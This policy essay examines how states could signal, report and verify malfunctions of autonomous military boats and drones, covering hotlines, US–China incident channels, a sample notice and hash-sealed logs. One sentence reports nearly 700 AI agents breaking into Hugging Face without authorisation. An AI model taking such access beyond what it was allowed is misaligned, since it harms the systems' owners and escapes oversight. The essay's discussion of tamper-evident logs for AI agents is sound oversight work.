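In the 2021 CNAS paper, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement to fill this gap. It would set rules for how autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles behave near another state's forces. States would share information about planned deployments in disputed areas, and officers from both sides would consult about incidents, possibly over a hotline. The agreement would not have to be legally binding, but states would probably have to write it down so everybody knew what to expect.

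Besides the 1972 agreement, Horowitz and Scharre cite the prize law that European states developed between the 12th and 19th centuries. Warships and privateers spent long periods out of contact with their governments, like a boat that has lost its link to headquarters. Prize law therefore specified in advance which ships they could attack, how they had to identify themselves and how they had to treat captured crews.

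The two authors prefer rules that a state would hurt itself by breaking. An army that refuses to take prisoners, for example, gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death. Without a general agreement, a government could still announce a rule, for instance that its boats will return fire. If every state announced this and no boat ever fired first, the situation might be stable.

But A's boat in the strait was already following this rule. It fired because it mistook a signal lamp, a means of communication that the 1972 agreement endorses, for gunfire. "Never fire first" is safe only if the software can recognise a first shot. Announcing the rule would still have helped B afterwards, because B's captain would have known to ask what the boat could have mistaken for gunfire and might well have thought of the lamp.

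Lauren Kahn, then at the Council on Foreign Relations, took up the idea in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* (2023). Kahn argued that governments had no established procedure for accidents involving autonomous systems and needed one that assigned responsibility and gave them a way to back down. In 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, had already called for US–Chinese confidence-building measures that would include military AI, citing the 1972 agreement as an example.

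When Horowitz returned to the proposal in 2026, he put more weight on exchanging information about systems militaries deploy, because he thinks a state has difficulty signalling that a software accident really was an accident. He expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime.

### Shugart's measures

Thomas Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, wrote both the 2024 CNAS study and the War on the Rocks article. He would begin with a declaration by the United States, and if possible by allies such as Japan and Australia, that they will apply the existing rules to uncrewed systems. Washington and Beijing would then make small amendments to their current agreements, and finally reach a fuller one. Shugart acknowledges that China might distrust rules that the United States had drafted and adopted first.

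The fuller agreement would provide working radio frequencies for crewed ships and aircraft to contact uncrewed ones. If every boat also had to answer a hail automatically, silence would be a sign of trouble. The parties would avoid blinding each other's navigation and collision-avoidance sensors or interfering with control links, and would keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed platforms.

Shugart also wants the two sides to define types of area where uncrewed systems would operate unarmed. He doubts that they would agree on permanent locations, so under his proposal either military could announce such an area during a crisis. If the strait had been one, A's boat could still have rammed the frigate, but it could not have fired a burst. According to the 2021 CNAS paper, governments hesitate over geographic limits because the most dangerous waters are usually disputed, and a state that keeps its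 boats out may seem to weaken its claim.

Shugart's standard signals are messages that a boat sends to those around it. Horowitz and Scharre had also considered using paint, lights or radio broadcasts to show how autonomous a system is. They compare this with a fighter pilot who tips a wing to show the missiles underneath. The other pilot can see real missiles, whereas a light that means "autonomous" shows only that somebody chose to switch it on. Boats also change modes, and even trained operators have misunderstood what their own systems were doing. A marking that B trusted but misread could be worse than no marking. A signal showing whether the boat is still under control would be more useful to B.

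### Showing loss of control

Shugart proposes that states communicate when an uncrewed platform has "gone rogue" and is no longer under effective control. Ships already have a similar signal. Under the collision regulations, a vessel is "not under command" if exceptional circumstances leave it unable to manoeuvre as the rules require. It shows two red lights, one above the other, at night and two black balls by day, and other ships generally have to keep out of its way. The signal is the same whether the engine failed or the captain made a mistake, so a crew can show it at once without admitting fault.

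Navies could copy that feature, but the existing signal does not cover the boat in the strait, which could still steer and was dangerous because of its gun. A signal for armed boats would have to mean that the operator cannot control the vessel or its weapons, even if the engine works. The regulations also exempt most vessels under 12 metres from showing the lights and shapes for "not under command", and many uncrewed boats are smaller than that.

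The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted a safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code, annexed to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* (2026), applies to cargo ships and excludes warships. It requires a "fallback state", a predefined condition that a ship enters when it can no longer stay within its operating limits. A ship that loses communications after a security incident should enter an appropriate fallback state and stay there until its operators regain secure control. The code also calls for alerts when a ship enters a fallback state and when it cannot enter one. These alerts are mainly meant for the ship's own crew and remote operators, but a naval version would have to inform other states' warships nearby.

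Navies that wait for civilian rules may wait a long time. In 2024 CNAS reported plans for a voluntary code for autonomous ships in 2025 and a mandatory one in 2028. The voluntary code took effect on 1 July 2026. An IMO report gives 2032 as the target for the mandatory code to enter into force, but several delegations considered that unrealistic and suggested 2036.

The Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI, which the United States launched in 2023, is also relevant to loss of control. States that endorse it promise to test military AI throughout its life, train people in its limitations, and put safeguards in place, such as the ability to detect unintended behaviour and deactivate a system that shows it. The declaration is not legally binding, and neither China nor Russia endorsed it in the first two years.

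These commitments concern what each state does within its own forces. If A kept its promise and deactivated the boat after the burst, B would see only that the boat had stopped and would not know whether it could fire again. A loss-of-control signal would make A's safeguard visible to B.

### Faked signals and silent boats

A could show the signal on a boat it had ordered to attack, and a boat with a real fault might fail to show it. Both problems reduce the signal's value, and Bayes' rule shows roughly how much. Suppose, again with invented figures, that in a crisis B thinks an attack and a malfunction equally likely before it looks for the signal.

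| Faulty boats that show the signal | Attacking boats that fake it | Chance of attack if B sees the signal | Chance of attack if B does not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 5% | 8% | 70% |
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 60% | 30% | 33% | 64% |

With the earlier threshold of one in ten, B would hold back after seeing the signal in the first two cases but not in the third, where attackers fake it too often. In the second case, B would be about 90 per cent sure that any boat without the signal was attacking, even if it was faulty. Making the boats themselves more reliable has the same drawback.

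Some faults would not trigger an automatic signal. A boat can detect that it has lost its link or its steering, but in the lamp accident the software had no indication that anything was wrong. An officer ashore would have had to notice the burst and switch the signal on. For lost links, engineers could reverse the design, so that the boat shows a light only while it receives regular confirmation from its operator. If the link or the power failed, the light would go out. But an attacker could then fake a failure by turning off the light.

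A navy that attacked under a false signal would also not be believed when it later used the signal honestly, just as a state that feigns surrender teaches its enemies to ignore its real surrenders. That prospect would deter a government that expects many more encounters in the strait, but not one that is about to start a war.

The better protection is to require visible actions from both sides when a boat shows the signal. The rules could require the boat to stop and point its gun away from other ships, and B's ships to move off and stop jamming. If the boat kept approaching, the captain could disregard the signal and defend his ship. A would gain little by faking the signal, because its boat would have to break these rules to attack. The rules would not protect B if A used the boat as a distraction while A's missile ships prepared to fire.

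States would find it harder to agree on who may recover a stopped boat. The 2014 US–China memorandum bars each side from boarding or salvaging the other's military vessels without consent. If a state's malfunction signal gave its rival permission to tow the boat away, the state would fake the signal less often, but it might also hesitate to send it after a real malfunction, because the rival's engineers could take the boat apart. In 2016 a Chinese ship seized an American underwater glider in the South China Sea and kept it for five days.

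### Who gains from ambiguity?

Some governments may not want their accidents to be recognisable. According to War on the Rocks, Chinese officials try to discourage American operations near China by deliberately making them seem riskier. Clear rules would weaken that pressure, since American captains would know which manoeuvres to take seriously. Rivals also provoke uncrewed systems to learn how they react, and a published rule would reveal some of that without any provocation.

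Some systems could not follow such rules and still serve their purpose. Submarines in the First World War could not follow prize law without surfacing, which exposed them to attack, and Germany turned to sinking ships without warning. Similarly, an underwater drone that depends on staying hidden will not carry a warning light. Such rules are more realistic for surface boats and large aircraft, which the other side can usually see anyway.

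Lin-Greenberg's wargames suggest that states treat drones as expendable, which can also make them useful in a crisis. A government can shoot one down to show resolve without killing anybody, which Shugart calls a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder. He reports that scenario exercises raised doubts that confidence-building measures would hold in a full-blown crisis, when both sides might want to use drones in this way. His proposals therefore let either side exempt uncrewed systems from every rule except the one on nuclear weapons, for as long as it needs to.

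This exemption might make the rules easier for governments to accept, but it would remove them when B most needs to recognise an accident. If A suspended the two-kilometre rule during a crisis, B's captain could no longer infer from a boat's approach that something was wrong. B might also take the suspension as a sign that A was preparing to attack. The two navies could reduce this danger by limiting the exemption to unarmed drones, which would preserve the half-rung while keeping the rules for armed boats.

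## How would one side tell the other that a system has failed?

A warning light works only for ships close enough to see it. To keep B's fleet commander from attacking the missile ships, someone on A's side has to get a message to him or his superiors before he decides. Several governments have already promised to send each other such messages, though mostly about nuclear weapons.

### Existing duties to notify

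In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Each had to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to nuclear war. The state that owned the weapon had to try to make it harmless or destroy it. Each side also had to report unidentified objects that its missile-warning systems detected, and signs of interference with those systems, if they could create the same risk. A duty to report what a state observes, as well as accidents it causes, would help in the strait, where B may know about the burst before A does. But a machine gun on a patrol boat would normally fall outside an agreement about nuclear war.

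India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to announce tests of ballistic missiles in advance. In 2007 they agreed to notify each other immediately of accidents with nuclear weapons that could spread harmful fallout or start a nuclear war. The BrahMos that landed near Mian Channu was a cruise missile without a nuclear warhead, and nobody had planned to test it, so neither agreement required India to notify Pakistan.

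The Vienna Document, a set of confidence-building measures among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), has a procedure for "hazardous incidents of a military nature", whether or not they involve nuclear weapons. According to *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025), the state whose forces are involved should inform the others, and any affected state may ask for clarification. Each state has a point of contact for such messages, and the members can discuss the incident at their regular meetings. The document does not mention military AI, and its list of weapons leaves out warships. China, India and Pakistan are not members of the OSCE.

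A right to ask is also of little use if the other side ignores the question. In February 2022 Ukraine used an adjacent provision to ask Russia to explain the troops massing near its border, and Russia did not answer.

Miotto does not expect the members to amend the document soon, because of Russia's war against Ukraine, but he thinks states could voluntarily apply its provisions to military AI. If a drone strayed into a rival's airspace because its navigation failed, the points of contact would quickly exchange technical and political information. States would also use a shared repository to record where each incident happened, what type of weapon was involved and what went wrong, such as a misidentified target. He suggests that states demonstrate new AI-equipped weapons to each other, as the document already requires for new types of major weapons.

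He expects governments to refuse to open their software to inspection but thinks they might show what the hardware does. He argues that a neighbour may care more about why a drone is patrolling the border than about how well its software works. That seems right for a new deployment, but less so for an accident. B already knows why A's boat is in the strait and needs to know what the boat does when somebody flashes a lamp at it. A demonstration would show this only if it included that test.

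Egel proposes an addendum to the Vienna Document, or a separate set of voluntary measures like those the OSCE adopted for cybersecurity. Each state would list its autonomous weapons and explain which functions run without a human, where a person can intervene and what limits its doctrine sets. Visitors could watch operators take control during training. If A's emergency message named the type of boat that had fired, B's officers could then use the list to check how much control A normally had over it. At present they would probably find little, because governments publish few details. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute had to search open sources in 2017 to identify 381 types of system with some autonomy.

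### Calls that nobody answered

Washington and Beijing have had direct lines since the late 1990s, but have often failed to use them when something went wrong. Hotline calls went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001, according to Karson and Koh in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a preview of research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. In 1999 Washington wanted to say that it had hit the embassy by mistake, and A needs to send much the same message about its boat.

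The two defence ministries have a separate line, the Defense Telephone Link, but a call on it needs 48 hours' notice. It went out of use after the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* says that Beijing suspended the hotline. Karson and Koh say that Beijing never formally suspended it but cancelled several other military dialogues, which made the line unusable in practice. Chinese officials again refused American calls in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. The governments agreed that November to reopen the line but have used it little since.

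Carla Freeman, of the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies, blames the hierarchy within the Chinese system. In an article quoted by The Straits Times, she writes that junior officers cannot take the initiative with Americans and that nobody wants to talk until the top leaders have agreed on a response, "which may take days if not longer".

Karson and Koh put more weight on politics, because Beijing has used silence to show displeasure. If Chinese officers do not answer because they lack permission, their leaders could give them limited permission in advance, but better procedures will not help if the leaders are staying silent on purpose. The silence after Pelosi's visit looks deliberate, while the refusals over the balloon fit either explanation.

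Freeman's account also suggests that an officer who needs the leadership's approval to answer a call probably needs it to make one, a problem that a better-staffed switchboard would not solve. If the boat in the strait were Chinese, its operators might know within a minute that nobody had ordered the burst and still have no authority to tell the Americans. India also left its hotline to Pakistan unused after the BrahMos launch, so the problem is not limited to China.

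### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Late on 25 September 2026, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's term for AI, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) said it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) noted that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. Seven weeks after the announcement, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

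The channel seems to be meant for companies' AI models, not for weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handled the preparatory talks, spoke of exchanging methods for testing advanced models before their release in a speech on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Commercial incidents have also shaped expectations of the channel. After nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely reason for an alert would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country.

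An armed boat might still qualify, because the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan. But if the governments don't settle this in advance, A's duty officer would have to decide during the event whether a misread signal lamp counts as a super-intelligence incident.

The two militaries are negotiating separately. China's foreign ministry said in September that they would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. Their working group on the subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Neither side announced a specific agreement. (UA.News calls this the group's first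 meeting, but China's defence ministry counted it as the fourth in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). It was probably the first since the September announcement.)

Negotiators were still making slow progress on the memorandum in November, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to the South China Morning Post, as cited in The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Officers from the two countries also met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air.

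The AI dialogue has produced less. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments held a first round in September and promised another by November. Neither seems to have published an account of a November session. The day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their contents or of when negotiations would begin. By early December the two governments had committed to an incident channel, but nobody outside them could say how an officer would use it.

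### Who should pick up?

Karson and Koh would put civilians in charge of the channel. Under one version of their plan, the State Department and China's foreign ministry would run it, with technical help from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Cyberspace Administration of China. Participation would be voluntary, and messages would contain technical facts without assigning blame or sharing intelligence. Three tiers would determine when and how the governments used the channel. The plan draws on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which distinguishes between sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them. The two sides would also exchange routine messages to keep the channel working, much as operators test the Washington–Moscow hotline every hour.

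They prefer civilians because political quarrels tend to disrupt military contacts first. The drawback is that a message about the boat would have to go from A's navy to its diplomats, then to B's diplomats, and then to B's fleet commander.

Their definition of an AI incident might also exclude the burst. It requires a danger to life or property that calls for "an urgent large-scale response", and two deaths on a frigate might not meet that standard. They would also leave clearly hostile acts by a state to other mechanisms. This is a sensible limit for a technical channel, but B does not know whether the burst was hostile and needs the message to help it find out. The governments could avoid the problem by letting the channel carry any incident the sender described as unintended.

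*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a later IAPS proposal by Godek and Elmgren, includes the armed forces. The dialogue would develop shared definitions, exchange information on risks, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards, much as navies did under the Incidents at Sea Agreement. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical, industry and cybersecurity officials, both military and civilian. Godek and Elmgren modelled the dialogue on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They argue that the two countries can keep such talks going if the meetings are regular, the scope narrow and both sides benefit.

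For military AI in the physical world, such as A's boat, they would adapt three existing defence channels: the maritime talks, the annual defence policy talks and the Defense Telephone Link. China cancelled meetings of the first two in August 2022 in response to Pelosi's visit, and the telephone link has the 48-hour rule. Under the plan, the two sides would still have a place to agree on forms and definitions in quiet periods, but they would have to change the telephone link considerably before either could use it to report a shooting.

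Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. He is mainly worried about automated exchanges in cyberspace, where one country's defensive software might respond to suspicious activity and the other might mistake the response for an attack. Over his hotline, a government could say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last message is particularly useful because A could send it before knowing what had happened. A military line is also the most direct way to reach B's fleet commander. But on the Chinese side, it would probably reach an officer like those Freeman describes.

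Sending the same message over both a military and a civilian line would be safer than choosing one. If each line had a 60 per cent chance of delivering it in time, and they failed independently, at least one would deliver it 84 per cent of the time. But in a serious dispute China might close both at once, and the chance would then be closer to 60 per cent.

The two governments could also ask less of the officer who answers the call. The first message does not need a reply, so a machine could acknowledge it and the officer could pass it on without speaking to the other side. The American and Russian nuclear risk reduction centres, which opened in 1988, already operate around the clock and use standard message formats. If both countries' leaders approved a similar form for incidents, the duty officer sending the message would only have to fill in the blanks. This would address the lack of authority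 that Freeman describes, for both sender and recipient, though a government could still choose to stay silent.

### A sample first notice

Suppose the boat fires at 02:00. Five minutes later, A's duty officer sends this message:

> At 02:00 one of our uncrewed patrol boats fired its machine gun close to your frigate, at the position given below. Our fleet headquarters did not order the boat to fire. We do not yet know whether anyone else did, or why it fired. We have ordered the boat to cease fire and stop, but have received no confirmation. Our other boats of this type in the strait are holding fire and moving away from your ships. Our missile ships are turning west, away from you. If the boat approaches you again, you may disable it, and we will not treat that as an attack. We will report again at 02:15 on this channel, even if we have learned nothing new.

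The notice avoids the terms "malfunction" and "loss of control" because B might define them differently and because, at 02:05, A does not know whether either applies. The notice says that headquarters gave no order, rather than that nobody did, because a local commander may have fired without approval.

Permission to disable the boat resembles the 1971 US-Soviet agreement's duty to make a stray nuclear weapon harmless. A loses little by giving permission, since the frigate will probably sink the boat anyway. A also needs to tell its own officers that it has given permission, or one of them might retaliate for the loss.

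The message does not include an apology because at 02:05 A may not know that anybody has died, and a duty officer cannot commit the government to compensation. Apologies can also take a long time to negotiate. After the Hainan collision, the American crew made an emergency landing in China, which held them for eleven days while diplomats argued over how strongly the United States should express regret. A could express regret in a later report without delaying the facts.

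### Ten minutes

Imagine that B's fleet commander believes he must attack the missile ships by 02:10 or risk losing his own. With invented but plausible times, the notice would reach him like this:

| Step | Minutes, if leaders approved the form in advance | Minutes, if a minister must approve the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A's duty officer learns of the burst | 1 | 1 |
| The officer checks that headquarters gave no order | 3 | 3 |
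| A minister approves the text | 0 | 30 |
| The officer fills in the form and sends it | 1 | 1 |
| B's watch centre reads and translates it | 2 | 2 |
| The text reaches B's fleet commander | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 39 |

With prior approval, the notice arrives with one minute to spare. If the duty officer takes three minutes to learn of the burst instead of one, the notice arrives too late. The two sides could save time by agreeing on translations of the standard sentences, leaving only positions, times and numbers to fill in. Someone on one of A's crewed ships could also read the text to the frigate by radio as soon as headquarters sent it. If the frigate's captain then took two minutes to pass it on, the fleet commander would hear it at 02:07.

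He would have almost no time to weigh A's account of the cause. The statement that the missile ships are turning away could change his mind, because he can check it on radar. In a crisis this short, that line should come first on the form. The next report would arrive five minutes after his deadline, too late to be useful.

The Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice, so it would be too slow if one side had to tell the other about a failure within ten minutes, or even within ten hours.

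### Ten hours

If the missile ships are out of range, B's ministers might have until noon to decide on a response. A half-hour wait for a minister's approval would then matter much less, but A would have to keep its statements consistent. By breakfast the sailors' deaths would probably be public, and journalists would be questioning A's defence ministry. If the ministry's spokesman blamed a technical fault while A was still telling B that the cause was unknown, B would have to guess which was true. A should give its spokesman the same text it sends to B, and explain in each new report what has changed since the last one and why.

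A could also learn enough in ten hours to send B something useful. If the boat's link came back at 05:00, engineers might find that its camera had recorded flashes just before it fired. A could then ask whether the frigate had been using a signal lamp at 02:00, and B could check the ship's log. B's leaders would have to authorise somebody to answer such factual questions. B would also have to decide how far to trust the recording.

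India's explanation of the BrahMos launch and Russia's reply to Britain would both have missed even this deadline. If Freeman is right that China may need days to decide how to respond, a ten-hour crisis could also end before China replied.

Regular reports could make such silences less dangerous, but a missed report could itself cause alarm. If A promised hourly reports and the 06:00 one did not arrive, B's ministers might think that A had been buying time. A should promise only what a tired duty officer can deliver, and the two sides should have a second route for the reports, since the frigate's jamming might have blocked the first.

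## Can a claim of malfunction be checked, or abused?

A's leaders could send B the same notice whether the boat had failed or they had ordered the burst. Suppose that B, after weighing what its ships saw, puts the odds of an attack at 1:3, a probability of 25 per cent, as with the lone drone in a crisis. A then says that the boat malfunctioned. If 90 per cent of states whose boat had malfunctioned would say this, but so would 60 per cent of states that had ordered an attack, the claim multiplies the odds by 60/90. B's estimate falls only to 18 per cent, so B would still strike if its threshold were one in ten.

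Suppose A offers evidence that 80 per cent of honest states could produce, but only 5 per cent of guilty ones could. The odds that A is guilty fall by a factor of 16, so B's estimate of the probability of guilt drops from 25 to 2 per cent.

Under these invented figures, if A says nothing, B's estimate of the probability that A is guilty also rises to 57 per cent, because 40 per cent of guilty states but only 10 per cent of honest ones would keep quiet. If B expects evidence and A has none, the estimate rises to 61 per cent. An honest state could easily have no evidence, because the frigate will probably have sunk the boat and its recorder seconds after the burst.

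### Wreckage and the victim's own records

Wreckage is better evidence of who built a machine than of what anyone meant it to do. In May 2026 a drone hit a block of flats in the Romanian city of Galati and put two people in hospital. According to The Straits Times' *Romania identifies drone behind strike on apartment block as Russian*, Romanian experts identified it within three days as a Russian Geran-2 from a Cyrillic inscription and from parts and fuel that matched earlier wrecks. That was a strong reply to the Russian embassy's accusation that Ukraine had staged the incident. But the inscription, parts and fuel would have been the same whether or not someone had aimed the drone at the flats.

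Greek investigators got further that month with a sea drone full of explosives, which fishermen had found on the island of Lefkada. They took it apart and studied its metadata and fuel levels. Eight days after the discovery, a security source said a technical malfunction had probably made it lose its way, according to The Straits Times' *Greek probe finds suspected Ukrainian sea drone lost course after malfunction*. Greece says the drone was Ukrainian, and Kyiv denies it, so the investigators reached this view without an owner claiming a malfunction. They also had an unexploded drone to examine, but some of its data remained encrypted.

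Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, wants to use wrecks to establish whether a weapon was autonomous. If it had no means of receiving remote commands, for example, it probably acted alone. In the strait, that would rule out that an officer ashore triggered the attack at 02:00, but not that someone programmed it before the boat sailed. Kallenborn also warns that advanced military drones may destroy themselves or encrypt their data to keep investigators out.

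Officials can make confident claims about an incident that the wreckage later contradicts, as happened after drones entered Poland in September 2025. Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, told lawmakers that nothing pointed to an error and that, from what he had heard from Poland, the drones were armed, according to Michigan Public (2025). Polish authorities then recovered the remains of 17 drones and found that none was armed, as Brussels Signal's *Poland rebuffs Trump suggestion that Russian drone incursion a possible accident* (2025) reported. The lack of weapons is consistent with either a navigation failure or a deliberate test of Poland's defences. The drones were probably Gerberas, which can serve as decoys, according to the Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*.

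The Gerbera drone's history was just as ambiguous. Meduza's *Poland's unwanted visitors* explains that Gerberas probably have basic navigation antennas and often stray when jammed, but had never crossed a border on this scale. Belarus blamed jamming and had warned Poland that drones were approaching. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs' *Russia's drone incursions* nevertheless describes plausible deniability as part of Russia's strategy. Polish counterintelligence was still examining the wrecks in early November, eight weeks after Warsaw had to decide on its first response, according to Euromaidan Press' *Poland still analyzing Russian drones that fell during September airspace breach* (2025).

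B can check its own recordings immediately, and A cannot have altered them. Suppose the frigate flashed its lamp only once in the hour before the burst, and its cameras show that the boat fired within a second of the flash. An order unrelated to the lamp would have had about a 1 in 3,600 chance of coming in that second. This is strong evidence that the lamp triggered the burst, unless an attacker knew of the flaw and waited for a flash to use as cover.

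A may not trust B's recordings, though, and B may not want to reveal how good its sensors are. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026), which deals with cyber-attacks, argues that a workable accountability system would have to exclude claims based on classified evidence that the accused state cannot test. Under such a rule, Britain could not have relied on its secret intercepts to dispute Russia's account of the RC-135 incident.

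### How to seal a log

The boat's own data would be the best evidence, but A controls it and has hours or weeks to edit it. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed a way to make such editing detectable. They wanted to enforce a ban on autonomous weapons by checking, after an attack, that a human had ordered it. Their method relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short code. Adapted to the strait, it would work like this:

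1. While the boat is at sea, its recorder stores what the camera sees, how the software classifies it, every command that arrives and every shot.
2. Right after the burst, the recorder runs the log through the hash function. The same log always produces the same code, a change to a single bit produces a different one, and nobody can work back from the code to the log.
3. The boat sends the code, with the time, to somebody outside A's control. A keeps the log itself.
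4. Later, A hands over the log, and the recipient runs it through the same function.
5. If the two codes match, A has not changed the log since the boat sent the first one.

With a code of 256 bits, a common length, A would need around 2²⁵⁶ attempts to find an altered log with the same code, which is far beyond any computer. The code also reveals almost nothing about the log. (If the log were short, B could guess its contents and test each guess, so the recorder should add a long random number before it calculates the code.)

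Gubrud and Altmann would store the codes in a "glass box", a device with openly known hardware and software. There would be one on the operator's console and another on the weapon. Inspectors from an international organisation would collect the codes periodically, which is too slow for an incident, and the weapon's box may have sunk in the strait. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, also allows for remote collection and suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the codes as a confidence-building measure before any treaty exists.

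Two navies could do it more simply. The boat could broadcast a new 32-byte code every few seconds, and the frigate could record each one. B would then have the codes even if it sank the boat, but they would be useless unless a copy of the log survived, either ashore or in a capsule that floats free.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) applies similar methods to software agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own. It aims to preserve the whole sequence of actions, including which human the system consulted. One way to do this is a hash chain, in which each entry's code is computed from that entry and the previous code. If A deleted the entry for an order to fire, every later code would change.

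No navy is known to use such a system on its boats. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) calls for tamper-evident logs on robots and drones, and notes that the automotive industry must already make vehicle software traceable, while drone makers face no equivalent requirement. It predicts that the first general rule will come only after an incident. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for records that let authorised parties reconstruct what an AI agent did, but it is a non-binding research agenda.

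### What a sealed log cannot show

A matching code shows that A did not alter the log after the recorder wrote it, but not that the log was accurate in the first place. A could have fed the recorder false pictures, sent the order to fire over a radio that the recorder did not monitor, or loaded the order before the boat left harbour.

To support a claim of malfunction, A has to show that no command came by any route. This is harder than Gubrud and Altmann's task, which is only to find the trace left by one human command. Under their proposed ban, a shot with no matching command would also be evidence of a violation, so A might have to choose between looking like an attacker and admitting to having an illegal weapon.

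A few prepared forgeries would make logs much weaker evidence. If 40 per cent of guilty states could produce a convincing log, instead of 5 per cent, the log would lower B's estimate of the chance of an attack only from 25 to 14 per cent. With a threshold of 10 per cent, B would hold back only if fewer than about 27 per cent of guilty states could produce such a log.

B can make forgery harder by comparing the log with its own records. The boat seals its log before A knows what the frigate recorded, so a fabricated log would probably have the wrong times for the lamp flashes. A could let neutral engineers play the recorded flashes to an identical boat and see whether it tries to fire. If A had sealed a copy of the software before the patrol, the engineers could confirm that A had not added the flaw afterwards. A guilty state would have to build in the flaw ahead of time and wait for somebody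 to flash a lamp, which is possible but takes much more planning than making a false statement.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that specialised hardware might one day let states prove how they have configured their drones, for instance to require a human in the loop. Such proof could help avoid accidental escalation, but it would weaken A's claim of malfunction if it showed that the boat could fire only with an officer's approval. Proof that the boat was set to return fire by itself would make the claim more plausible.

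B may need human sources to learn whether somebody gave an order by another route. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends whistleblowers and interviews because they can test a wider range of claims than technical methods, which often verify only narrow ones. The paper is about AI development, but the point also applies to a patrol boat. The fullest account of the BrahMos launch came out because a dismissed officer went to court.

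Even a perfect log of the boat would not show who was responsible for it. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates the questions of whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, and argues that answering one does not settle the others. In his reply to Sisson, Sun Chenghao calls for crisis channels to include technical ways to tell a real failure from a hostile act, but he does not specify any. Sealed codes would be a reasonable start, since the two sides could exchange them without revealing the logs.

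### Conduct that costs something

A can also support its claim by doing something that would put an attacker at a disadvantage, such as ordering every boat of the same type back to port, which B could confirm by radar. If 70 per cent of honest states would do this within an hour, but only 15 per cent of guilty ones, B's estimate of the probability of an attack would fall from 25 to 7 per cent before anyone had read a log.

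To support a claim of malfunction, A has to give up something an attack would need. If A planned to strike with its missile ships, it could send its patrol boats home with little effect on the plan. And if A's leaders ordered a single burst to frighten B, they have already done what they wanted, so they would lose little from a week in port. An honest A would lose more by grounding the fleet, since that would leave a disputed strait to B's patrols. A would be more willing to do it if B had promised in advance not to move into the area A's fleet had left.

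A government that stages an accident may also plan the withdrawal, the apology and the forged log that follow. B should therefore not treat each of these as separate evidence, just as it should not count ten boats running the same software as ten separate observations.

Compensation is weaker evidence of innocence. On 25 December 2024 Russian air defences hit an Azerbaijan Airlines aircraft near Grozny, and 38 people died when it crashed in Kazakhstan. Russia at first refused to accept responsibility. According to JAMnews' *Deal on Azerbaijani plane downed by Russian air defences*, President Putin said in October 2025 that two missiles fired at Ukrainian drones had exploded about ten metres from the aircraft because of a technical malfunction. He promised to pay compensation and to punish those responsible.

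In April 2026 Russia and Azerbaijan announced a settlement over the Azerbaijan Airlines crash that included compensation. Their statement attributed the crash to the "unintended operation of an air defense system in the airspace of the Russian Federation", as quoted in Report's *Russia to pay compensation over AZAL plane crash* (2026), but did not say whose system it was. OC Media's *Russia agrees to pay compensation for Azerbaijan Airlines crash* found no details of the amount or the recipients, and the official investigation in Kazakhstan was still under way. Russia had closed its criminal case, and Azerbaijan in effect dropped its demand for punishment.

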